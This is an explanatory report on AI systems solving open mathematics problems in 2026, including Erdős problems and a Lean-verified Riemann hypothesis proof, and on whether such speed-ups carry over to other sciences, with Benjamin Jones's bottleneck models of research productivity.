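# Whether AI speed-ups in mathematics will carry over to other sciences, and what that would mean for research productivity and economic growth

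## What happened in mathematics in 2026, and what "carrying over" means

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems began solving open problems in mathematics far faster than mathematicians had, including one that had stood for 167 years. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, including mathematical arguments, in response to requests. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their success has led people to ask whether research in physics, biology, medicine and engineering will speed up in the same way, and how much faster economies would grow if it did.

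### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils. They solved five of the six problems, as Quanta Magazine reported in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Olympiad problems have known answers, so these results did not show whether a model could find anything new.

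The first new results were modest. A team that included the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by repeated variation and selection, on 67 problems. According to their November 2025 paper, it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the rest. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to work on the question, open since 1983, of whether a widely used method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on that point. ChatGPT kept producing faulty proofs, so Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back. After working for about 12 hours over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full proof followed a few days later.

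By early 2026 the models needed less of this help. In February, entrants in a challenge called First Proof had a week to get their models to answer ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to appear in training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reported results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade.

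On 28 August OpenAI began training another internal model. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 problems.

Mathematicians took up the tools over the same months. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *AI in math* that the share of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before journal review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Six percent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use, so the figures are a rough guide to how much use grew.

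The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a classical formula estimates how many lie below any number *x*. The size of the error in that estimate depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that their real parts all equal 1/2.

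If that is so, the error grows roughly as *x* to the power 1/2. One of OpenAI's October results had shown that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16. Leaving aside constants and slower-growing factors, the estimate could be off by about 100 trillion under the October result, and by about 100 million under the Riemann hypothesis.

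MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose where to look, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to another that seemed to offer a way to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

### Formal proof and Lean

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. That is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

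Lean is a programming language for formal proofs, which a program can check. The author, human or machine, writes out the definitions, the statement to prove and every inference, and a checking program confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. The check also makes the reputation of the proof's author irrelevant, which is why mathematicians could accept a proof of that length without reading it. Within a day, independent mathematicians had run several Lean checkers over the whole proof, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, had endorsed it.

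Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This is easy for the zeta function. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement of OpenAI's October zeta result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. A problem that needs many new definitions leaves more room for a mismatch.

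### The October release in numbers

The 6 October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, and the figures Leech and colleagues compiled on it are the best evidence of what a single model could do. The model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete Lean certificate, a formal proof that the Lean checker had accepted. Only 21% were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single object. Most of the rest were general proofs, which must cover every case.

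Errors turned up quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and by 10 October it had repaired 14 more. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on that scale as normal in research mathematics. Still, this count of errors is a minimum, since hardly anyone had read the papers closely. OpenAI warned in its notes to the release, partly reproduced in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

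The model's failures matter as much as its successes for judging what it can do. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it produced a publishable result on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Much of the difference probably comes from which problems were included, and neither rate would reliably predict how the model would do on a problem picked at random.

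The results cost little to produce. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If that average leaves out failed attempts, and each of those cost as much as a success, the price per solved problem rises about elevenfold, to between $1,000 and $11,000. That is still much less than the months of an expert's salary that such a problem would normally take.

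The zeta result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably cost far more than the average. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders cannot tell how much humans steered the model in most of the others.

### Counting solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by djbinder (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, is the most direct attempt to measure the speed-up. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. By this count, the pace rose from under one problem a year to the equivalent of 64 a year.

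The recent pace on this list cannot last, because it would exhaust a list of 100 problems in about a year. Part of the jump comes from clearing a backlog, and how fast mathematicians and machines add good new problems will matter more later. djbinder tested the suspicion that AI mostly refutes claims by finding a lucky counterexample, and the data did not support it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

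Ranking by mentions also favours problems that are old, easy to name and in large fields, which aren't always the most important. Some famous problems lead nowhere, and a whole area can depend on an obscure one. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks by importance instead, using language models to compare problems in pairs. OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of those 500. The ranking is a useful second measure, but some of the models used come from companies whose work it helps to score, and ProofAtlas warns that it does not represent expert consensus. Epoch AI uses an editorial board of mathematicians to help sort a much smaller set of open problems into tiers of significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

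Even a perfect ranking would cover only questions that someone had already written down. Nicholas Williams, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), pointed out that the profession also has to work out which conjectures are good. A problem's change of status from "open" to "solved" can also mislead. Many early AI solutions concerned a list of Erdős's problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps online. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them changed status in this way between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years before and were only now rediscovered.

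### Problems solved and understanding gained

Research productivity links AI speed-ups to economics. It means the results a field gets per unit of effort, with effort measured in researchers, hours or money. The measure depends on what counts as a result.

Research productivity in mathematics has risen enormously if it is measured by solved problems, but much less so far if it is measured by gains in what people understand. In *The Mathocalypse*, written the day after the October release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The new proof had a Lean certificate, but she found the paper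 impossible to read without AI help, and asked another OpenAI model to piece together one of its central claims from statements scattered through the text.

The Riemann proof is a more extreme case. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have little idea why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reported that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

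People disagree about how much this matters. Nicholas Williams thinks human understanding must always be the end goal. Aaronson expects that once mathematicians understand the ideas in the 372 results, they will do new things with them, some of practical value. But he also allows that people may instead leave both the understanding and the applying to AI models.

The October release gives that alternative some support. One of its proofs shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the release, and four further papers in the release cite the zeta result. So models can build on theorems that people have not digested, at least inside mathematics. Turning a theorem into a better engine or drug also takes other work, and the release does not test that.

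### Three routes out of mathematics

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) said that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discovery in medicine, engineering and other fields that depend on mathematics. This could happen in three different ways, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

Transfer of ability means that the AI abilities that worked in mathematics also work on another field's research tasks, such as planning an experiment or interpreting its data. OpenAI is referring to this when it writes about testing its models on "mathematics and other sciences". Proofs are weak evidence of transfer, because strength in mathematics does not guarantee strong performance on the other field's own tasks. Performance on those tasks would be better evidence. In September, Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra led other models on mathematics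 benchmarks but not on software engineering, where a computer can also check much of the work. Because the comparison is between models, it shows that Astra's lead did not extend to software engineering, not that Astra was poor at it.

Transfer of results means that other fields or industries use the new theorems themselves. OpenAI argued in September that new mathematics "may result in a wide range of applications". Evidence of such transfer would be a product, method or calculation that was not possible before. In October Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing, and breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. But on a billion data points, the formula implies a saving of less than one part in a trillion. Leech and colleagues saw no practical value in the zeta result, since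 the prime-testing algorithms it improves in theory are already fast. Both judgements came within days of the release, too soon to catch uses that take years to develop.

Transfer through AI research means that AI speeds up work on AI itself, and the better AI then helps every field. It could reach even a science that has no use for new theorems and where today's models perform badly. AI research already overlaps with mathematics. The method Ryu studied belongs to a family of techniques central to training neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, and a few months after sharing his proof he took leave from his university to join OpenAI. To establish this route, researchers would have to show that AI systems are improving faster because AI is doing part of the work. OpenAI's internal model solved its hundredth problem 24 days after its training began, which shows how fast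 abilities can rise, but not how much AI contributed to that speed.

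## Why mathematics was easier for AI than most sciences

AI's success in mathematics is due partly to the models and partly to mathematics itself. A computer can check a proof conclusively with little computation. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and they had already written down thousands of open problems. A failed attempt uses few resources, and almost all mathematical knowledge exists as text. Few other sciences have all of these features, which helped companies train their models and then helped people apply the models to open problems.

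### Cheap and decisive checking

Companies train a language model in two broad stages, first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because this takes a great many attempts, a computer has to be able to score each one with little computation. In mathematics, a program can do this by comparing the model's answer with the correct one when a problem has a single right answer, or by running a formal proof through the Lean proof checker, which accepts or rejects it.

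In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton (2025) writes that wherever a computer could easily score performance, as in board games and video games, researchers needed relatively little effort to build systems that beat humans. Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment at the research organisation ARC, thinks automatic scoring also drove much of the progress in mathematics that took models from school arithmetic to Olympiad gold in four years.

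It is unclear how much formal proof contributed to that training. A reader who replied to Hilton guessed that the Olympiad models had learned to check ordinary written proofs. Hilton agreed that formal proof had probably not driven those results, but thought answer keys had mattered. Unsolved problems have no answer keys, but a proof checker doesn't need one, so it can still supply rewards when a model works on them.

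The same check helps people who use a finished model. They can run the model many times on one problem and keep only the answers that pass, so even a model that is usually wrong becomes useful. Ordinary written proofs take far more labour to check. In the second round of the First Proof challenge, thirty referees read 39 solutions, with two or three referees on each. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that referees have to repeat all that work for every new AI system.

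Lean spares referees the work of checking a proof, but someone must first translate the proof into Lean. The OpenAI model's answer to Erdős's unit-distance problem was 18 pages of prose. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep earlier result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

Models have tended to improve more slowly at tasks where nobody can compute a reward. Hilton's example in 2025 was managing a small business, at which AI was still unimpressive. In science, it can take generations to find out whether an idea is right. Terence Tao gave the example of Copernicus in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Terence Tao*. Copernicus placed the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately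 than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had refined for a millennium. A program that scored theories by accuracy would have ranked Copernicus's below Ptolemy's until Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses.

### What a check costs

A system that is right in 9% of attempts needs an average of about 11 attempts to produce one correct result (1 ÷ 0.09), and somebody has to check all 11. OpenAI's model produced a publishable result on close to 9% of problems for the October release. If an attempt costs *a* dollars and a check costs *c* dollars, each correct result costs (*a* + *c*) ÷ 0.09. The table compares a $1 check, such as a run of the Lean checker, with a $50,000 check, such as a laboratory study.

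| | Cost per correct result, $1 check | Cost per correct result, $50,000 check |
|---|---|---|
| 9% right, $300 per attempt | $3,344 | $558,889 |
| 9% right, attempts free | $11 | $555,556 |
| 18% right, $300 per attempt | $1,672 | $279,444 |

With the $1 check, nearly all the money goes on generating attempts, so cheaper AI makes results cheaper, but with the $50,000 check even free AI would cut the total cost by less than 1%. Better accuracy would help much more, and so would a cheap way to screen ideas before the expensive study. For example, if a $100 computer simulation could discard nine in ten of the wrong ideas and keep all the right ones, the cost per correct result would fall from $558,889 to $105,000. A laboratory would therefore gain more from AI that predicts which experiments will fail than from AI that proposes more experiments.

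All these figures assume that the check is never wrong. Lean's checker accepts almost nothing false, but laboratory studies make mistakes. If nine out of 100 ideas are true, a study that accepts every true idea and 5% of false ones will accept those nine and four or five false ones, so about a third of the accepted ideas will be false.

Tao gave Patel an example of how an imperfect check can mislead. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, was based on only six data points, and it was right. Johann Bode later fitted a different pattern to the planets' distances. His pattern predicted a missing planet between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers then discovered Uranus and later the asteroid Ceres, and both fitted the pattern. Those matches turned out to be luck when astronomers found Neptune nowhere near the predicted distance.

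### No experiments, and failures that cost little

*How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) describes "experiments" in mathematics and theoretical physics as cheap, fast and digital. AI systems that try to run parts of laboratory research must still mix reagents, grow cells, wait for reactions and cope with noisy data. This slows training as well as research. A model can practise on a huge number of mathematical problems in the time one cell culture takes to grow. Hilton expects companies to eventually pay for slow real-world feedback on tasks that are valuable enough, but thinks building the means to collect it could put those tasks two to five years or more behind mathematics.

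Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, measured the cost of failure in mathematics. They had five AI models try each of 68 open Erdős problems once, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and accepted only proofs that passed a Lean checker. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Its other 66 attempts used up their budgets but caused no other losses. At that rate a solution costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem.

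Tao compared the models of early 2026 to machines that can jump two metres, set loose in the dark among cliffs of unknown height. They often crash or jump the wrong way, but sometimes they land on a ledge that nobody had reached. This approach works only because a failed attempt in mathematics wastes very little. A failed synthesis uses up materials and weeks of a chemist's time, and a failed treatment can hurt patients, so researchers in those fields have to choose their attempts much more carefully. Reinforcement learning is also harder in those fields, since a model learns by failing often.

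### Problems already stated, in a literature made of text

A model in training needs a large supply of problems, graded from easy to hard. Mathematics has centuries of exercises and contest questions, and Hilton thought that language models could probably write more. People using a finished model need open problems stated precisely enough to attempt. Bloom supplied many of these after he began listing Erdős's problems for his own use in 2023, and by August 2026 his site held 1,217. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Erdős had scattered them through more than a thousand papers, sometimes in ambiguous wording, and how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Contributors to a Google DeepMind project had also translated many into Lean, so people had done much of the preparation before companies tried their models on the list.

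In many sciences, researchers are still working out what question to ask. Burtsev and colleagues report that AI can propose conjectures in mathematics too, but that most are trivial, already known or false, and experts have to pick out the few worth pursuing. The supply of good problems may also shrink. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that AI users are mining fruitful open problems like a non-renewable resource. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it first with AI, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

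Mathematical literature suits language models because it is nearly all text and its core is unusually reliable. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, attributes this reliability to the way mathematicians keep refining old results. Over decades they restate a theorem in its natural generality, replace its first proof with a better one and connect it to neighbouring results, until it enters the textbooks. The models learn from these refined results. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes him crediting AI's success to these "very mature theories and textbooks".

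Most other sciences also have textbooks, but their researchers rely on instrument readings, physical samples and skills that people learn by hand and seldom write down. A model trained on every paper about a laboratory technique may still lack the knowledge of a good technician.

### The Erdős problems as a test

All Erdős problems share the advantages just described, but they vary widely in difficulty and in how much attention they have received. They can therefore show whether AI succeeded only on a certain kind of problem.

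By March 2026 AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems. Tao told Patel that almost all of these had essentially no literature, because Erdős had mentioned them once or twice and hardly anyone had tried them. The solutions typically combined an obscure technique with another known result. Only one to two percent of AI attempts succeeded, according to a database described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reported Tao's observation that solutions tended to be simpler when AI did more of the work alone. He attributed this partly to selection, because people can cheaply run an AI system unattended over a long list of neglected problems.

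In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its system had settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

The test that Adamczewski and Bloom published in September was much harder. Bloom chose its 68 problems for their interest and apparent difficulty, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the four older models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a computing cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem.

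One of the five problems dates from 1931 and concerns sets of *n* different positive whole numbers in which every possible selection has a different total. The first *n* powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, whatever *n* is. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^*n*. Two of its four attempts succeeded, costing $405 and $1,384.

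Within a few months, AI had gone from solving forgotten problems to solving some that specialists had worked on for decades. Bloom, who had earlier criticised using his list to measure AI, called the solutions to three famous Erdős problems a watershed. Difficulty still mattered a lot, since every attempt failed on 63 of the 68 problems. The score may also understate what Astra could do, because a model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before it finishes translating the argument into Lean.

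The branch of mathematics seemed to matter too. Quanta Magazine noted that most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models had done better than in other branches. Since then, OpenAI's August results have also covered group theory and operator algebras, and its later results extended to more areas. Results on the Erdős problems don't show how well AI would do on work that is hard to check, because anyone can state these problems precisely and a computer can check the answers.

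### Cheap ideas and the bookends

Tao argued to Patel that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, much as the internet did for communication. But research has a dozen or so parts, including choosing a question, collecting data, testing a hypothesis and explaining the result, and when one part speeds up, the others limit overall progress. Tao thinks the limiting part is now verification, which means finding out which of thousands of candidate theories are true and which of those matter. Journals were already reporting large numbers of AI-generated submissions. Kepler could spend years trying bad ideas because he could test them against Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times more precise than any before them. Without that precision he would not have found his laws.

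Lean has again moved the bottleneck in mathematics to a later stage. In his essay, Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. Lean speeds up verification, so proofs pile up at the later stages, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Tao considers the last stage the most valuable and the least open to AI, and thinks many applications become feasible only after it.

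The Erdős test suggests a qualification to Tao's claim. Astra failed on 66 of the 68 problems in the main run, even though checking a proof took almost no effort. The difficulty was in finding a proof (and perhaps writing it in Lean). Plausible ideas are now easy to produce in every field, but correct ideas about hard problems are still hard to find. Tao's claim fits best where a field has many plausible candidates and each one is expensive to test, which describes much of biology and medicine better than it describes the hardest mathematics.

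The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, uses the term "bookends" for the human decisions before and after a task that AI can do. ChatGPT can write a letter, but a person must first decide what letter to write, to whom and why, and must afterwards decide to send it and take responsibility for it. Those decisions were always part of the job, but nobody noticed them until a machine took over the writing. In the October release, mathematicians had supplied the opening bookend by writing the conjectures. Lean did part of the closing one, and trained people had to do the rest. Gans expects expertise to concentrate on signing off, partly because people may start to order theorems only when they need them.

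Choosing a question and checking the answer both take much more work outside mathematics. A drug, for example, needs years of trials before it can be approved. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that even in mathematics, discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it. Burtsev and colleagues wrote in June that AI still lacked the "taste" to judge which questions are worth asking. The models' record on problems that mathematicians had already chosen and stated is therefore a poor guide to how they would do in a field where researchers are still working out what to ask.

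### Will the abilities transfer?

One reason to expect AI speed-ups in mathematics to carry over to other sciences is that the models are general. *Import AI 442* (Clark, 2026) describes a shift from highly specialised mathematics systems to general-purpose models. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such models, but the August results support his point. They came from an early version of Astra, which OpenAI later released as a general product. Another reason is that the abilities behind the results, such as coding, searching the literature and reasoning for hours, are useful in every science. The evidence for this is good too. In January a Google DeepMind team working through 700 Erdős problems found forgotten solutions to nine of them in old papers, and Astra's two successes in the main Erdős run took 15 and 16 hours of unaided work.

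We need more evidence to conclude that other sciences will speed up in the same way. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI companies chose mathematics because it is a proxy for almost any activity that takes a lot of intelligence. That may explain their choice, but it does not show that mathematics is a good proxy. Hilton says that specialised mathematical skill seems to transfer little in humans, and that transfer is generally worse in machine learning. He also says that mathematical training may already be improving models' other abilities, and that he had not looked at experiments that could settle the question.

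Hilton's main argument against a broad speed-up is that a lack of formal results does not hold back most experimental sciences. He considers an AI system that could prove or disprove, within hours, anything a human mathematician could settle in ten years. He expects that such a system would help cryptography, programming languages and formal verification (proving that software does what it should) most, followed by areas such as experimental physics and computational chemistry. Most laboratories would still need better coding, better robots and progress on tasks that are hard to define.

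One reader replied that cheaper mathematics might change how people work. Some industries may build and test prototypes only because that costs less than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. The reader could not name such an industry, so the objection remains a possibility. Another reader thought AI systems that excel at anything easy to check would greatly speed up AI research. Hilton deliberately left that feedback out of his forecast, so his argument does not count against speed-ups reaching other sciences through AI research.

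Hilton wrote his note in the second half of 2025, after the Olympiad gold medals and before AI had solved any famous open problem. He expected AI to become vastly better than humans at mathematics in the late 2020s or early 2030s. About a year later, he wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. Because that mistake was about mathematics, it doesn't weaken the claim that laboratory research is rarely held up by a lack of theorems.

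The two arguments conflict only in part, because Hilton's point is about whether formal results transfer and the case for general models is about whether ability does. An AI system could help a biologist a great deal without proving any useful theorems. The disagreement is about how far skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to score. Hilton thinks some skills carry over and the rest will need expensive training data.

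### How six fields compare

The table rates six fields on the five features. The ratings are rough, and conditions vary within each field. For example, a chemist who predicts a molecule's properties by computer works in conditions closer to those of theoretical physics than to those of bench chemistry. Theoretical computer science is the study of what computers can calculate and how fast, and most of its results are proofs.

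| Field | Cheap, decisive checking | Freedom from physical experiment | Problems already stated | Cheap failures | Literature in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Strong, once someone has written the proof in Lean | Complete | Many, often in ready-made lists | Yes, only computing time | Nearly all |
| Theoretical computer science | Strong for proofs; running a program can test many other claims | Complete | Many | Yes, only computing time | Nearly all, plus code |
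| Theoretical physics | Good for calculations; only observation can confirm a theory | Complete until the theory needs testing | Many, though some rest on ideas without an exact definition | Yes, until someone builds an experiment | Mostly |
| Chemistry | Moderate: measurements can be clear, but each takes bench work | Low, except in computer modelling | Some, such as making a given molecule | Moderate: materials and staff time | Partly; also measurements and hand skills |
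| Biology | Weak: results are slow and noisy | Low | Some, but many questions are loosely defined | No: months of work, cells or animals | Partly; also large data sets and hand skills |
| Clinical medicine | Weak: large trials give statistical answers after years | None | Many clear ones, such as whether a drug works | No: high costs and possible harm to patients | Partly; also private patient records |

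## How bottlenecks limit the speed-up of a whole field

An AI assistant might plan a chemist's experiment, analyse the data and write the paper within an hour. But if running the experiment still takes two months, the chemist will publish somewhat more than before, though nowhere near a hundred times more. The experiment has become the bottleneck, the step that AI does not speed up and that limits the pace of the research.

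In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks to work out how much bottlenecks matter. In his model, a field's speed-up depends on the share of its tasks that AI can do, how good AI is at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the field.

### When every task is essential

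In the simplest case, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so no amount of extra data analysis can make up for a missing experiment. Let *s* be the automated share, the fraction of the project's human hours that AI can take over, and let *b* be how many times faster AI does that work. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 100 × (1 − *s*) hours of human work and 100 × *s*/*b* hours of AI work. Therefore:

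speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*b*)

If AI does half of the 100 hours of work ten times as fast as people would, the total falls to 55 hours (50 for people and 5 for AI), a speed-up of 1.8. Even if AI did its half instantly, people would still need 50 hours for theirs, so the speed-up could never exceed 2. The table gives the speed-up for other values.

| Automated share | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
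|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 94% | 6.5 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI can do only half of the work, the whole field can at most double its speed, however fast the AI is. A 16-fold speed-up requires AI to do about 94% of the work even if it works instantly, and nearly 99% if it works 20 times as fast as people.

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when part of it is sped up. If *b* is instead how many times cheaper AI makes its share of the work, the formula also gives the increase in research per dollar.

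### Jones's formula

Real projects are more flexible than this. A chemist can run more simulations and fewer reactions, up to a point. Jones allows for such trade-offs in an idea production function, a formula that links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of progress. It gives the speed at which research improves some outcome *Z*, such as the efficiency of solar cells or the survival of heart patients:

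improvement in *Z* per year = ζ *Z*^φ [∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ)

The expression in square brackets combines the outputs *r*(*j*) of all the research tasks, which Jones numbers from 0 to 1. The constant ζ sets how productive research is overall. Each advance makes the next one easier if the exponent φ is positive and harder if φ is negative.

The exponent θ determines what kind of average the formula takes, and so how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one of them without limit. If θ = 1, the formula takes the ordinary average, which also rises without limit. If θ = −1, it takes the harmonic mean, which stays below 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches fixed proportions, where the result equals the lower of the two outputs and so stays at 1.

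Economists usually describe the same property by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Here it equals 1/(1 − θ). For θ = −1 it is 0.5, so when one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, researchers use about 5% more of it relative to the other. When tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the elasticity is zero. Whenever the elasticity is below one, the scarce task limits output.

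Jones then considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget *D* between people and machines. It uses a machine for a task only if the machine does more per dollar than a person would. If the laboratory spends its money as well as possible, the result is:

growth rate of *Z* = ζ *Z*^(φ−1) *D* / [γ(μ/*M*)^*q* + (1 − γ)(*w*/*H*)^*q*]^(1/*q*)

Here γ is the share of tasks that machines do, *M* is the machines' average productivity at those tasks, and μ is the price of a unit of machinery. Researchers earn a wage *w* and have productivity *H*. A unit of work therefore costs μ/*M* when a machine does it and *w*/*H* when a person does it, and the expression in square brackets averages the two costs. The exponent *q* is θ/(θ − 1), which equals 1/2 when θ = −1 and approaches 1 as proportions become fixed. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

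### Marginal returns to intelligence

In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and called this the "marginal returns to intelligence". Jones's formula gives an answer. Let *k* be the share of research spending that goes on machines, and let their productivity rise by a factor λ. Then:

speed-up = [(1 − *k*) + *k*/λ^*q*]^(−1/*q*)

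When *q* = 1, this is the fixed-proportions formula with *k* in place of *s*. For small improvements, each 1% gain in machine productivity speeds up progress by *k*%. In American and OECD figures, salaries are about two thirds of research spending, so *k* is about a third, and a 1% gain speeds up progress by about a third of a percent.

Each further improvement in machines speeds up progress by less. As machines do their tasks more cheaply, the laboratory spends a larger share of its budget on the human tasks that now limit its progress, and *k* shrinks. If θ = −1, a tenfold improvement lowers *k* from 33% to about 14% and speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. A hundredfold improvement raises that factor to 2.0, and unlimited improvement raises it to 2.25. This limit assumes that AI does everything the laboratory now uses machines, materials and buildings to do. If AI does only half of those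 tasks, the limit falls to 1.44.

The results change when AI also takes over tasks from people. The next table uses Jones's formulas for this case, assuming that AI is unlimited at the tasks it does and that *k* starts at a third.

| Bottlenecks | Elasticity of substitution | AI takes over no human tasks | AI takes over half of them | AI takes over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
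| θ = −1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 9 | 225 |
| θ = −1/2 | 0.67 | 3.4 | 27 | 3,375 |

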